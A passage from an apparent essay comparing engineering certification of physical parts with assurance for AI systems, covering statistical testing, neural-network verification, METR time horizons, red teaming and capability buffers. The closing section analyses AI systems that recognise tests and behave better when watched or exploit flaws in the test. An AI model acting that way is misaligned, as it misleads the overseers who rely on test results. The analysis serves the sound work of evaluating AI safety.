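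Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against the practice. In the mathematics, each run of a program is like the toss of a coin, with the same chance of failure every time. They give the example of a program that adds one to a counter whenever it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535, after 65,535 successful runs in a row. Another program mishandles February 29, so if it started on March 1, 2016, it would run for about four years before failing on February 29, 2020. They also object to adding up the hours of many copies, since a million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance that any of them will run for two.

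Butler and Finelli had already answered the more general version of this objection. They argued that a program can have a failure rate, even though it stays the same, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to a frozen network.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. The counter and the leap-year bug violate conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood also insist on, because the chance of failure depends on history in the first program and on the date in the second. Ladkin and Littlewood also complain about developers who collect operating hours and "put in the numbers". Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between uses. The runway network is far more complicated than an interlock, but it also stores nothing between images. In this respect the statistics suit it better than they suit most conventional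 programs, and they suit the agent worse.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on a disciplined development process and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its requirements. They cite aviation's safety record, which is a good argument for using this approach on conventional software. But the approach depends on precise requirements and a design that people or proof tools can analyze, and neither exists for a neural network that recognizes runways in images. Anyone who rejects statistical testing for such a network has to find other evidence or decline to approve the network.

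### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can sometimes learn more from testing a language model than whether it passed. The model chooses each word or piece of a word at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Testers with access to those probabilities can work out how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it did not give that answer in the test.

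In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict the risk of bad behavior when a model answers far more queries than anyone tested. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model does something specific and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the risk comes mainly from the few highest. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows. They fit this pattern to a small set and extend it to a much larger one using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

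By comparison, after 1,000 clean answers, the 3/n rule would still allow for 3,000 bad ones in the next million. With a forecast, the developer could learn that a few bad answers are likely at that scale, early enough to act. This would be a significant help for a product that may answer millions of queries a day.

But the forecast is accurate only if the pattern in the test queries continues among rarer ones, whereas the 3/n rule holds however the failure probabilities are spread among the queries. Butler and Finelli's growth models also relied on extending a trend, though Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against larger sets of queries. Both the rule and the forecast require future queries to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so neither holds against a determined attacker. Testers must also define the bad behavior in advance. They can do this for instructions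 to make a nerve agent, but it is much harder for an AI travel agent, which could spend someone's money badly in hundreds of ways.

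## What happens between the tested points: physical parts and neural networks

An airline can use statistical testing to estimate how often the runway network is likely to go wrong, but not to determine whether it will work tomorrow, in light and at an angle that nobody tested. Approvals still cover untested cases. For example, engineers shake or pull a bracket at a few loads and then approve it for every load below a limit.

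Metal can change abruptly, and a neural network's output usually changes without jumps as its input changes, even though the network is software. So the common explanation that matter changes gradually and programs jump does not quite account for why engineers can infer behavior between tested points for metal but not for software.

### From Parnas to provably continuous programs

Parnas (1985) made an influential version of the argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, and he wrote to explain why nobody could trust the shield's software.

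Engineers describe most traditional products with continuous functions, in which a small enough change in input produces only a very small change in output. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises". If a beam bends 10 millimeters under one load and 11 under a slightly larger one, it will not bend 50 under a load in between. Interpolation means inferring what happens between tested points from the results at those points.

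Digital systems move between separate states. If a system has only a few, engineers can test them all. They can test a computer chip piece by piece, because it consists mostly of repeated small circuits. Software has far more states and little repetition. A program may handle thousands of inputs correctly and fail on the next, like a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows.

Parnas qualified his claim about physical systems by noting that engineers have to keep every component within its normal operating range and run tests to confirm it stays there. He also described hybrid systems, such as circuits with diodes, which behave continuously except when a diode switches. Engineers list the diodes' possible states, which are usually few, and analyze each one with continuous mathematics.

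The software-testing researcher Dick Hamlet later argued that continuity would be useful in programs too, but he concluded that testers could not, in practice, check for it mechanically in programs with loops.

Other computer scientists got further by using proofs instead of tests. A program that switches between two calculations doesn't jump at the switch if both give the same result there. For example, a program that halves x when x is greater than 2 and otherwise computes 11 − 5x is continuous, because both calculations give 1 at x = 2. The researchers used a largely automatic tool based on this kind of reasoning to try to prove 13 standard algorithms continuous, and succeeded with 11, including several for sorting lists and finding shortest routes.

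If one road gets slightly longer, the length of the shortest route changes only slightly, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads. The agent makes the same kind of choice when it books a trip. If an airline raises a fare by a dollar, the lowest available price rises by at most a dollar, but the cheapest flight may now leave from another airport. Complete software systems contain many such choices and are rarely continuous as a whole.

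### How many tests it takes to cover a region

Continuity alone does not help a tester much, because a continuous function can still be extremely steep. The tester needs a limit on the steepness. The Lipschitz constant is the most a function's output can change per unit change of input. If it is L, then for any two inputs x and y

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

When a system has several inputs, |x − y| can mean the largest difference in any single input. The program above has a Lipschitz constant of 5, which comes from the steeper of its two branches.

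Suppose a system has three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a Lipschitz constant of 2. Suppose also that every test leaves a margin of 0.2, meaning that the output is at least 0.2 on the safe side of the limit. Changing the inputs by up to 0.1 each can move the output by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it cannot cross the limit. Each test therefore covers a small cube that reaches 0.1 in every direction and is 0.2 wide. Five of these fit along each side of the whole region, so a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 tests covers every possible input. With d inputs and a margin of m, the number of tests is

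N = (L / 2m)ᵈ.

| Inputs | Lipschitz constant | Tests along each input | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 125 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | 125 million |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | about 95 trillion |

A larger margin reduces the number of tests needed. If every test left a margin of 0.4, three tests along each input would be enough, so 27 tests would cover the region that took 125.

Images have far too many inputs for this. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and even at the gentle slope of 2, the number of tests needed would have more than 105,000 digits. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of those combinations look like static and no camera would produce them. A camera's view on an approach depends on far fewer things, such as the airplane's position, the light and the weather. But nobody can list them all, for the same reason that nobody can specify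 in pixels what a runway looks like.

The tester also has to get the Lipschitz constant from somewhere other than the tests, because a narrow spike between two grid points would not show up in the results. For the bracket, engineers get the constant from mechanics. As long as the metal springs back to its original shape, the stress is usually proportional to the load, so an engineer who knows the stress at one load can calculate it at another.

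### Where metal changes abruptly

Physical parts also have spikes, for example at resonance. Suppose a simple structure has 1% of the damping needed to stop it from oscillating. A force that shakes it at half its natural frequency moves it about a third farther than a steady force of the same strength would. At one and a half times its natural frequency, it moves about 20% less far than under the steady force. A tester who tried only those two frequencies would miss the spike at the natural frequency, where the structure moves about 50 times as far as under the steady force.

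A slender strut under compression shortens slightly as the load grows, then at a critical load it buckles, suddenly bowing sideways. The critical load falls with the square of the strut's length, so doubling the length cuts it to a quarter. The thin struts in many optimized parts may be prone to buckling, and an engineer who checked only the stress could miss it.

Brittle fracture is even more sudden. A crack can stay the same length for years and then run through the whole part in an instant. The stress needed for this is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so a crack four times as long breaks the part at half the stress.

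In all these cases, engineers can use measurements to calculate where the abrupt change will occur. For example, they computed the EXCITE bracket's lowest natural frequency before anyone made the part. Engineers have not always known which changes to check for. During the Second World War, some American cargo ships broke in two, partly because their steel became brittle in cold water, and engineers learned from those failures to test steel at low temperatures.

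Engineers can interpolate between tests of a bracket because they have a theory of where interpolation fails, not just because the bracket is a physical object. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit was also physical, but nobody could have calculated beforehand that it would start to fail outside a range of about 10 °C.

### Networks are continuous, but steep in directions nobody can list

Most neural networks are continuous functions. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Both steps are continuous, so a network built from them is too. If one pixel gets slightly brighter, the corner positions that the runway network outputs will move slightly or not at all. The output of a network that sorts images into categories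 can jump from one category to another, but the scores that determine the category change continuously.

Such a network also has a Lipschitz constant, and the simplest way to bound it is to multiply the bounds for each layer. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the whole network can magnify it at most 2²⁰ times, or about a million. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the input change that one layer stretches the most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches the most. But the true constant is very hard to compute for a large network, and a covering argument based on the bound of a million would require too many tests to be practical.

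Researchers know that a network's output can change sharply when its input moves in certain directions, because they can construct adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. Training calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the network's error. An attacker who has the weights can use a similar calculation to adjust each pixel so that the error increases.

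Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because it has so many pixels. A simple example is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, with weights of equal size, where each input goes up or down by one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about √150,528 ≈ 388 times the effect of changing one input. An attacker who chooses the direction for each input can make all the changes add up, which shifts the sum by 150,528 times that effect. A tester who added random noise to the images would typically see less than 1% of this worst shift. Real networks are more complicated, but small effects can add up in the same way.

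Average and worst-case error can therefore be far apart. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of each for networks that classify images. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance. Its probabilistic local robustness is the chance that it gives the same answer for an image picked at random within that distance. A network could score 99.9999% on the second measure and still fail the first.

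Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on where the inputs come from. Nobody normally adjusts individual pixels between an airplane's camera and its runway network, so the average over realistic approaches matters more there. Testing a random sample of approaches puts a limit on that average whether or not the network is smooth. But if the network can be right about one image and wrong about a nearly identical one, success on one approach gives testers little reason to trust it on a similar one. Glare or a dirty lens might happen to change the image in a way that causes an error, and engineers have no list of such changes like the one they have for metal. The worst case matters more for the agent, because it reads web pages written by strangers, some of whom will look for that case on purpose.

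### Proving a property for every input in a range

A mathematical proof can cover a region without a grid of tests. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems* describes Reluplex, one of the first tools to do this for a useful network.

A ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, much as a diode does with electric current. With each ReLU fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find its worst case. In Parnas's terms, the network is a hybrid system, but the number of states is no longer small. The network the Stanford researchers studied has 300 ReLUs and so 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Reluplex detects and skips combinations that no input can produce, which left about a million cases, few enough for a computer to check.

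The network belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its five inputs describe the situation in the air, and its five outputs determine which turn the system advises. An engineer can ask whether the system ever fails to give an alert when another aircraft approaches from the right. If the tool proves that it never does, the proof covers every point in that region of inputs.

Verification tools have become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest that still includes 186 questions about 45 ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all 186. They proved the stated property in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in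 the other 47.

The leading tools send a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For every number in a layer, they calculate a lower and an upper bound from the previous layer's bounds. If the final bounds are on the safe side of the limit, the property holds for every input in the range.

The bounds tend to be too wide. Suppose part of a network computes x − x for some x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms as unrelated can only bound it between −1 and 1. Better tools track how the numbers depend on one another. They also split the input range into smaller pieces and analyze each one separately, which can take a long time.

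*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifying such properties is difficult because the problem is NP-hard. In the worst case, the work required by every known method can grow explosively as the network grows. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that in principle they never prove anything false but may fail to reach an answer.

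### How large a network these tools can handle

Nobody can define the set of all pictures of a snowy runway, so researchers usually try to prove a narrower claim, that the network's answer for one test image stays the same as long as no color value changes by more than a fixed amount, called the radius.

Developers can train a network to make these proofs easier, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. For a radius of 2 steps on the 255-step scale, one network got 83.5% of the test photographs right, and a tool could prove that its answer was right throughout the radius for 66.0%. For a radius of 8 steps, a network of the same type got only 57.2% right, and the tool could prove this throughout the radius for 35.5%. Across six networks in this group, the tool had reached no result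 after 1,000 seconds for about 5% of the photographs.

The results of the winning tool in the 2026 contest give an idea of the current limits.

| What the network does | Weights | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Steers a taxiing airplane, using generated camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Generates images of a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
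| Recognizes objects in a room as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Sorts photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs matters as well as the number of weights, as it did in the covering calculation. Each team that proposed a set of questions chose how hard to make them, so the table is not a fair ranking. For the photographs in 100 categories, the team left out the questions that a basic method could already prove.

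Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The contest includes two that classify images, but their proposers deliberately kept them small, with about 70,000 weights each, compared with billions in language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) calls network verification an open problem despite years of effort, as does the 2026 report.

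Developers might verify something like the runway network with the method researchers used on the taxiing network. The researchers joined the steering network to a second network that generates camera images from four numbers: the airplane's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image that the generator can produce from a given range of those numbers. Tools proved that the steering stayed within the expected range in 59 of the 60 cases. But the proof applies only to generated images, so if the generator never produces patchy snow, the network's behavior in patchy snow remains unknown.

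The questions about objects in a room are based on dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, but they allow very little camera movement. In one example, the camera can move only a hundredth of a millimeter forward or back. At that rate, covering a single straight approach of 5 kilometers to a runway would take 250 million separate proofs. The steps could probably be longer, because the view of a distant runway changes less than the view of nearby furniture when the camera moves. But airplanes don't all fly exactly the same line, so other lines would need proofs too.

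Engineers also have to trust the verification tool. In the main part of the 2026 contest, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The winner gave one such answer and the runner-up gave none, although the runner-up's developers had created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Engineers could then rely on the proof without trusting the program that found it, whether a person or an AI wrote that program.

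Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on an airplane rounds numbers to a finite number of digits. The result for a case very close to the limit may therefore differ in practice.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

Because proofs take so much computation for large networks, some researchers settle for statistical evidence. Kaulen and colleagues describe a method, used in one of the tools, that can handle larger networks and more inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

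Katz and colleagues also check individual answers while the network is in use. When an image arrives, their program records the network's answer, makes many copies of the image with small random changes, and counts how many get the same answer. If the count is above a threshold, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise it flags the image for a person to examine.

They reason that an adversarial example is a kind of glitch, surrounded by images on which the network gives a different answer. For a genuine image, the network should give the same answer on most of the neighboring images. Developers choose the threshold and the amount of alteration in advance by testing many values on genuine images and on adversarial examples made with known attacks. The threshold can differ between categories because a network may be much more stable on some than on others.

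Katz and colleagues say that for some categories the method works well enough to meet aviation requirements. That is a bold claim, because the method's settings depend on known attacks, and a new attack might produce examples for which the network gives the same answer on slightly altered copies. The method also cannot catch a mistake that the network makes consistently. If the network classifies a wet taxiway as a runway, it will probably do the same with every altered copy, and the answer will pass.

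To use this for the runway network, developers would have to measure how widely the corner positions scatter, because there are no categories to count. A pilot on final approach also has no time to study flagged images, so the software could withhold the position instead, which is safer than giving a wrong one.

### Rewording a request to a language model

The agent's inputs are requests and web pages made of words, so it's not obvious what lies "between" two of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A method that treats the model as a black box may have to try every text to prove that a property holds for all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts that are 20 tokens long, and a request to book a trip can easily be longer.

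A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and its output changes continuously with those numbers. Developers could therefore try to limit how steeply the output changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this approach is a poor fit for language. The limit applies to distances between lists of numbers, not differences between texts, and the bounds get looser with every layer. Limiting the steepness would also prevent the model from concentrating sharply on the few words that matter, as it must for tasks with exact steps.

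An agent should react sharply to some small changes in its instructions. "Book the refundable ticket" and "book the non-refundable ticket" differ by a few letters but call for different purchases. A certifier would want a model that responds to changes in meaning and ignores changes in wording that don't affect meaning, but nobody has a measure of distance between sentences that reliably separates the two.

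Changes in wording can affect a language model's answers. Researchers have repeatedly found that changing the punctuation of test questions or the order of the answer options can shift a model's score by many percentage points. Much of this work used older models than those behind today's agents, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The 2026 contest includes a related test of much smaller networks. A language model turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then sorted them, for example by whether the user was asking if they were talking to a robot. Researchers made variants of each sentence by altering letters, replacing words or paraphrasing the whole sentence. They then took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variants.

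The network was supposed to give the same answer everywhere in each box. The best tools proved that it did for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found a violation in the other 662, even though the researchers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so these results don't measure how often the networks fail on reworded sentences. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the larger part of the system.

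### Why a smooth average does not settle a single case

Language models are much more regular in the aggregate. As developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power, its average error in predicting text tends to fall along a smooth curve, and they use such curves to estimate how well a model will perform before they train it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers also rely on a regular pattern across many queries. These trends might be a reasonable basis for hoping to interpolate between tested points after all.

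But an average can be smooth even if every case in it changes abruptly. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and each task flips from failure to success once models reach a certain size. If the flips happen at different sizes, each one raises the score by a tenth of a percentage point, and the score climbs steadily. A developer could use the curve to predict how many tasks the next model will complete, but not which ones.

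The average can also hide sensitivity to wording. An agent might complete 900 of 1,000 booking requests in one wording and 900 of the same requests in another. If no request fails in both wordings, the outcome of 200 requests depends on the wording, even though the average stays at 90%.

A travel company can use the average to estimate how many wrong tickets it will have to refund, but not to rule out that the agent will email a customer's passport details to the wrong hotel. One such email in a million bookings would not visibly change the curve.

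## Safety margins and tests meant to cause failure

If engineers pull on the EXCITE bracket with 156 newtons and it springs back undamaged, they don't need to test any smaller pull in the same direction, such as 130 newtons or 40. Engineers call this a proof test. A similar test would be very useful for neural networks, which have far too many possible inputs to test one by one.

### Loading a part beyond its service load

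NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines the limit load as the largest load a structure may experience in its service life. A proof test applies more than the limit load but less than the load that would permanently bend the part. The standard is for launch vehicles and their payloads, but its factors can be applied to the bracket as an illustration. The parachute shock gives the bracket a vertical limit load of about 130 newtons. NASA lets engineers test the part that will fly at 1.2 times the limit load, which is 156 newtons. They must design the part not to bend permanently below 1.25 times the limit load or break below 1.4 times. After the test, they inspect the part and check that it still works. For crewed spacecraft, NASA's usual practice is to test a separate copy, which never flies, at 1.4 times the limit load.

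The US factor for airliners is 1.5, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010). NASA's factors vary with the material and the testing:

| Structure | Design factor against breaking | Test factor |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, flight part tested | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Metal, separate copy tested | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Glass under pressure | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Glass not under pressure, tested | 3.0 | 1.2 |
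| Glass not under pressure, untested | 5.0 | none |

Glass needs a larger factor because it always contains flaws, and moisture helps cracks in it grow. Engineers can skip the test for some glass parts if they make the parts strong enough. NASA lets them skip it for a metal structure only if they use a larger factor and also give a rationale, for example that the structure is simple and its loads are well known.

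A factor of 1.4 does not correspond to any particular failure rate. NASA relies on it because it has worked for structures with well-defined loads, well-understood materials and designs that engineers can analyze. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, so a factor developed for metal structures would mean little for them.

### Why surviving more implies surviving less

The proof test works only if engineers can rank conditions so that a part that survives one condition will also survive every condition ranked below it. Such a ranking saves a lot of testing. The gently varying system with three inputs in the last section needed a grid of 125 tests. If raising any of its inputs always made failure more likely, one test with all three at their highest values would be enough.

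Engineers don't need a design rationale for this. Stress normally rises in proportion to the load, so a pull of 156 newtons produces 1.2 times the service stress even in struts that nobody thought to examine. But engineers do need mechanics to know that a larger load produces more stress, and where that stops being true.

A safety margin holds separately for each direction of load, so NASA's strength tests normally cover the critical loads along three perpendicular axes. A part that survives one hard pull may still fail after a million gentle ones, so NASA has engineers design for at least four times the expected service life when they assess fatigue.

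Sometimes a larger load makes a part safer. Pressure inside a thin-walled tank can help keep the wall from buckling, so a buckling test at high pressure would be too easy to pass. NASA requires engineers to combine the lowest expected pressure with the increased values of the other loads, which they can do only because they know which loads help.

For the runway network, success at 5 kilometers doesn't guarantee success at 500 meters. Distant runways can be difficult because they may be only a few pixels wide, but Valentin and colleagues also found large errors in images where part of the runway was out of frame, which can happen when the airplane is close. Fog may be a better way to order tests by difficulty, although a network trained mostly on hazy images could conceivably fail on a clear day with sharp shadows.

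Developers can still use a margin here by testing the network in thicker fog than the approval will allow, which would protect against a slightly wrong visibility report. They would also have to test it in thin fog and clear air, since they have no theory that lets them skip the easier conditions.

### Task length as a measure of load

For the agent, the best-developed candidate is how long a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this to calculate a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed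 half the time. This time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much faster.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore meant cutting the task length by a factor of almost 11, far more than the safety factors engineers use for metal.

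The same curve shows what more reliability would cost. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a β of about 0.58. At that value, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This is an extrapolation and nobody has measured it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

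The factor of 11 is uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the human times might make the 50% horizons of the strongest models about 30% too high and the 80% horizons about 20% too low. If both corrections applied to Opus 4.5, the factor would fall to about six.

Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR has had trouble measuring them. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and raised the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours and 20 minutes. Only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours had measured human times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. When METR added an early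 version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR's own title for the update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An engineer can often test a bracket by pulling on it until it breaks, but METR keeps running out of tasks that the strongest models fail.

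### Passing a hard task and failing an easy one

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not support the inference behind a proof test, because a task's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, so something other than length determined most of these results.

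The ordering also gets weaker for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If that holds for travel bookings, limiting the agent to 2-minute jobs would make it little more reliable than allowing 30-minute ones. This finding is another reason to distrust the seven-second extrapolation, which runs through the 2-to-30-minute range.

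A change in the type of task can matter more than a large change in its length. METR (2026) reports that models' horizons were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes when operating a computer by sight, which is how the agent books a trip. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a certifier could not have predicted its size from the software results.

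Ordering tasks by price doesn't work either. METR notes that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with the models' success rate, even though more expensive jobs should take engineers longer.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which presumably takes a person much less than a week. The agent's work includes many small judgments, such as whether a traveler would accept a 5 a.m. departure to save $40, and success on programming tasks that take a person a week is weak evidence that it will make those judgments well.

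Developers could look for a narrower ordering within one use, such as whether an assistant that correctly books a trip with five flights will also correctly book the same trip with two. They could test random pairs of bookings and count how often the assistant gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong. If 300 independent pairs produced no such reversal, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of reversals. This would be useful, but it is ordinary statistical testing, with all its assumptions about future use, whereas engineers get the bracket's ordering from mechanics before they run the test.

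### What red teaming can show

Red teaming means paying people to try to make a system misbehave. It is the closest equivalent to an overload test for the agent, because a red team puts more pressure on the system than most users will.

If a red team gets the booking assistant to reveal another customer's passport number, this proves that its safeguards can fail, but doesn't show how often they would fail in ordinary use or how far the assistant falls short. By contrast, when a bracket breaks at 120 newtons, engineers know that it needs to be at least 8% stronger to carry the limit load. The assistant's developer can fix the weakness that the red team found, but still won't know how many others remain.

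An unsuccessful attempt to make the system fail is harder to interpret, because it shows only that certain people, with a certain amount of time and access, did not find a way. Pulls on a bracket can be ranked by force, but attacks have no known ranking, so a system that resists an expert's attacks may still fail when an amateur tries something different. An ordinary customer with an odd itinerary might cause a failure that no expert thought to look for.

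More effort makes a clean result more convincing. Suppose a red team works for 1,000 hours and finds nothing. Under Littlewood and Strigini's even-odds rule, the chance that another 1,000 hours of similar work would also find nothing is about one half. If 10,000 people each spent six minutes a day trying to misuse a popular agent, they would put in 1,000 hours every day, and once one of them found a method that worked, the others could copy it. I would therefore treat a clean red-team report as evidence that the obvious weaknesses are gone, not as a safety margin.

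### Buffers below a dangerous capability

Safety margins transfer better to AI when the claim is that a model *can't* do something. More time, better tools and more computing power should generally make a model more capable, so a model that fails at a dangerous task with the best available help will probably also fail with less. This is close to what a proof test needs, which is that passing under harsher conditions implies passing under milder ones.

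Developers have to supply that help well. When METR ran the same tasks with two sets of supporting software, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 minutes with the other. The inference also assumes that the model performs as well as it can during the test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves a margin for weak testing and fast progress. The company sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Reaching an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. The company tries to give models suitable tools and computing power in its evaluations, but it acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does.

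Google DeepMind calls the distance between the two levels a safety buffer. In the framework's first version, from 2024, the company based the buffer on the gap between rounds of evaluation, since a model might otherwise cross the critical level before anyone tested again. Under the current version, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small, rather than apply a fixed factor like NASA's 1.4.

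Task length can illustrate how large such a buffer might need to be, although Google DeepMind doesn't define its buffer this way. Suppose a developer tests every six months. If horizons double every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, they grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests. If they double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports for recent models, they grow by a factor of 3.2. Measurement error adds to this, since the upper end of METR's January confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. A developer who wanted to allow for both the faster growth and the measurement error would set the alert at about a seventh of the dangerous level.

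Which rate of progress to assume is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own work, where the length of task that models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. A buffer based on that slower rate could be smaller. But somebody trying to misuse a model may have a well-defined goal and many attempts, which is closer to METR's test conditions than to ordinary office work. The faster rate therefore seems safer to use.

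A buffer is useful only while a model remains below the dangerous level. OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so it can no longer argue that the model is below that level. It has to show that its safeguards will hold. No test, including red teaming, yet provides a margin like the bracket's for that claim.

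## Systems that can recognize or exploit a test

When an engineer bolts the EXCITE bracket to a shaker table, the metal responds to the vibration as it would to the same vibration on the balloon. The test can mislead if the laboratory is warmer than the upper atmosphere, but the engineer can correct for that. The metal's response doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it. Test evidence relies on this, but an AI system may behave differently in a test than in use.

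Suppose a system fails at rate p in situations it treats as tests and at rate q in situations it treats as real. It treats a fraction a of the test cases as tests, and a fraction b of the cases in real use. Then

measured failure rate = a·p + (1 − a)·q

failure rate in use = b·p + (1 − b)·q

and the rate in use exceeds the measured rate by (a − b)·(q − p).

For example, a system might treat 70% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, never fail when it does so, and otherwise fail 1% of the time. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.3%, while users would experience 0.9%. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but no closer to 0.9%. But the error disappears if the system treats the same share of test cases and real cases as tests, so showing that a system can recognize tests does not by itself show that the test results are wrong.

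The runway network keeps no information from one image to the next, so it will behave differently in flight only if the images differ from those used in testing. Testers can largely prevent that difference by using images from real flights. The agent reads instructions, files and web pages, any of which may reveal that a task is artificial. It can also find ways to score well without doing the task.

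### Optimizing for the test

In hardware design, early topology optimization programs sometimes filled part of a structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty elements, in which the solid ones touched only at their corners. A real part would be very weak there. In 1995, Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund showed that stress calculations using the simplest kind of element greatly overestimated a checkerboard's stiffness. The algorithm was exploiting this error in the simulation. Engineers now avoid the problem with more accurate elements or filters that rule out such fine patterns.

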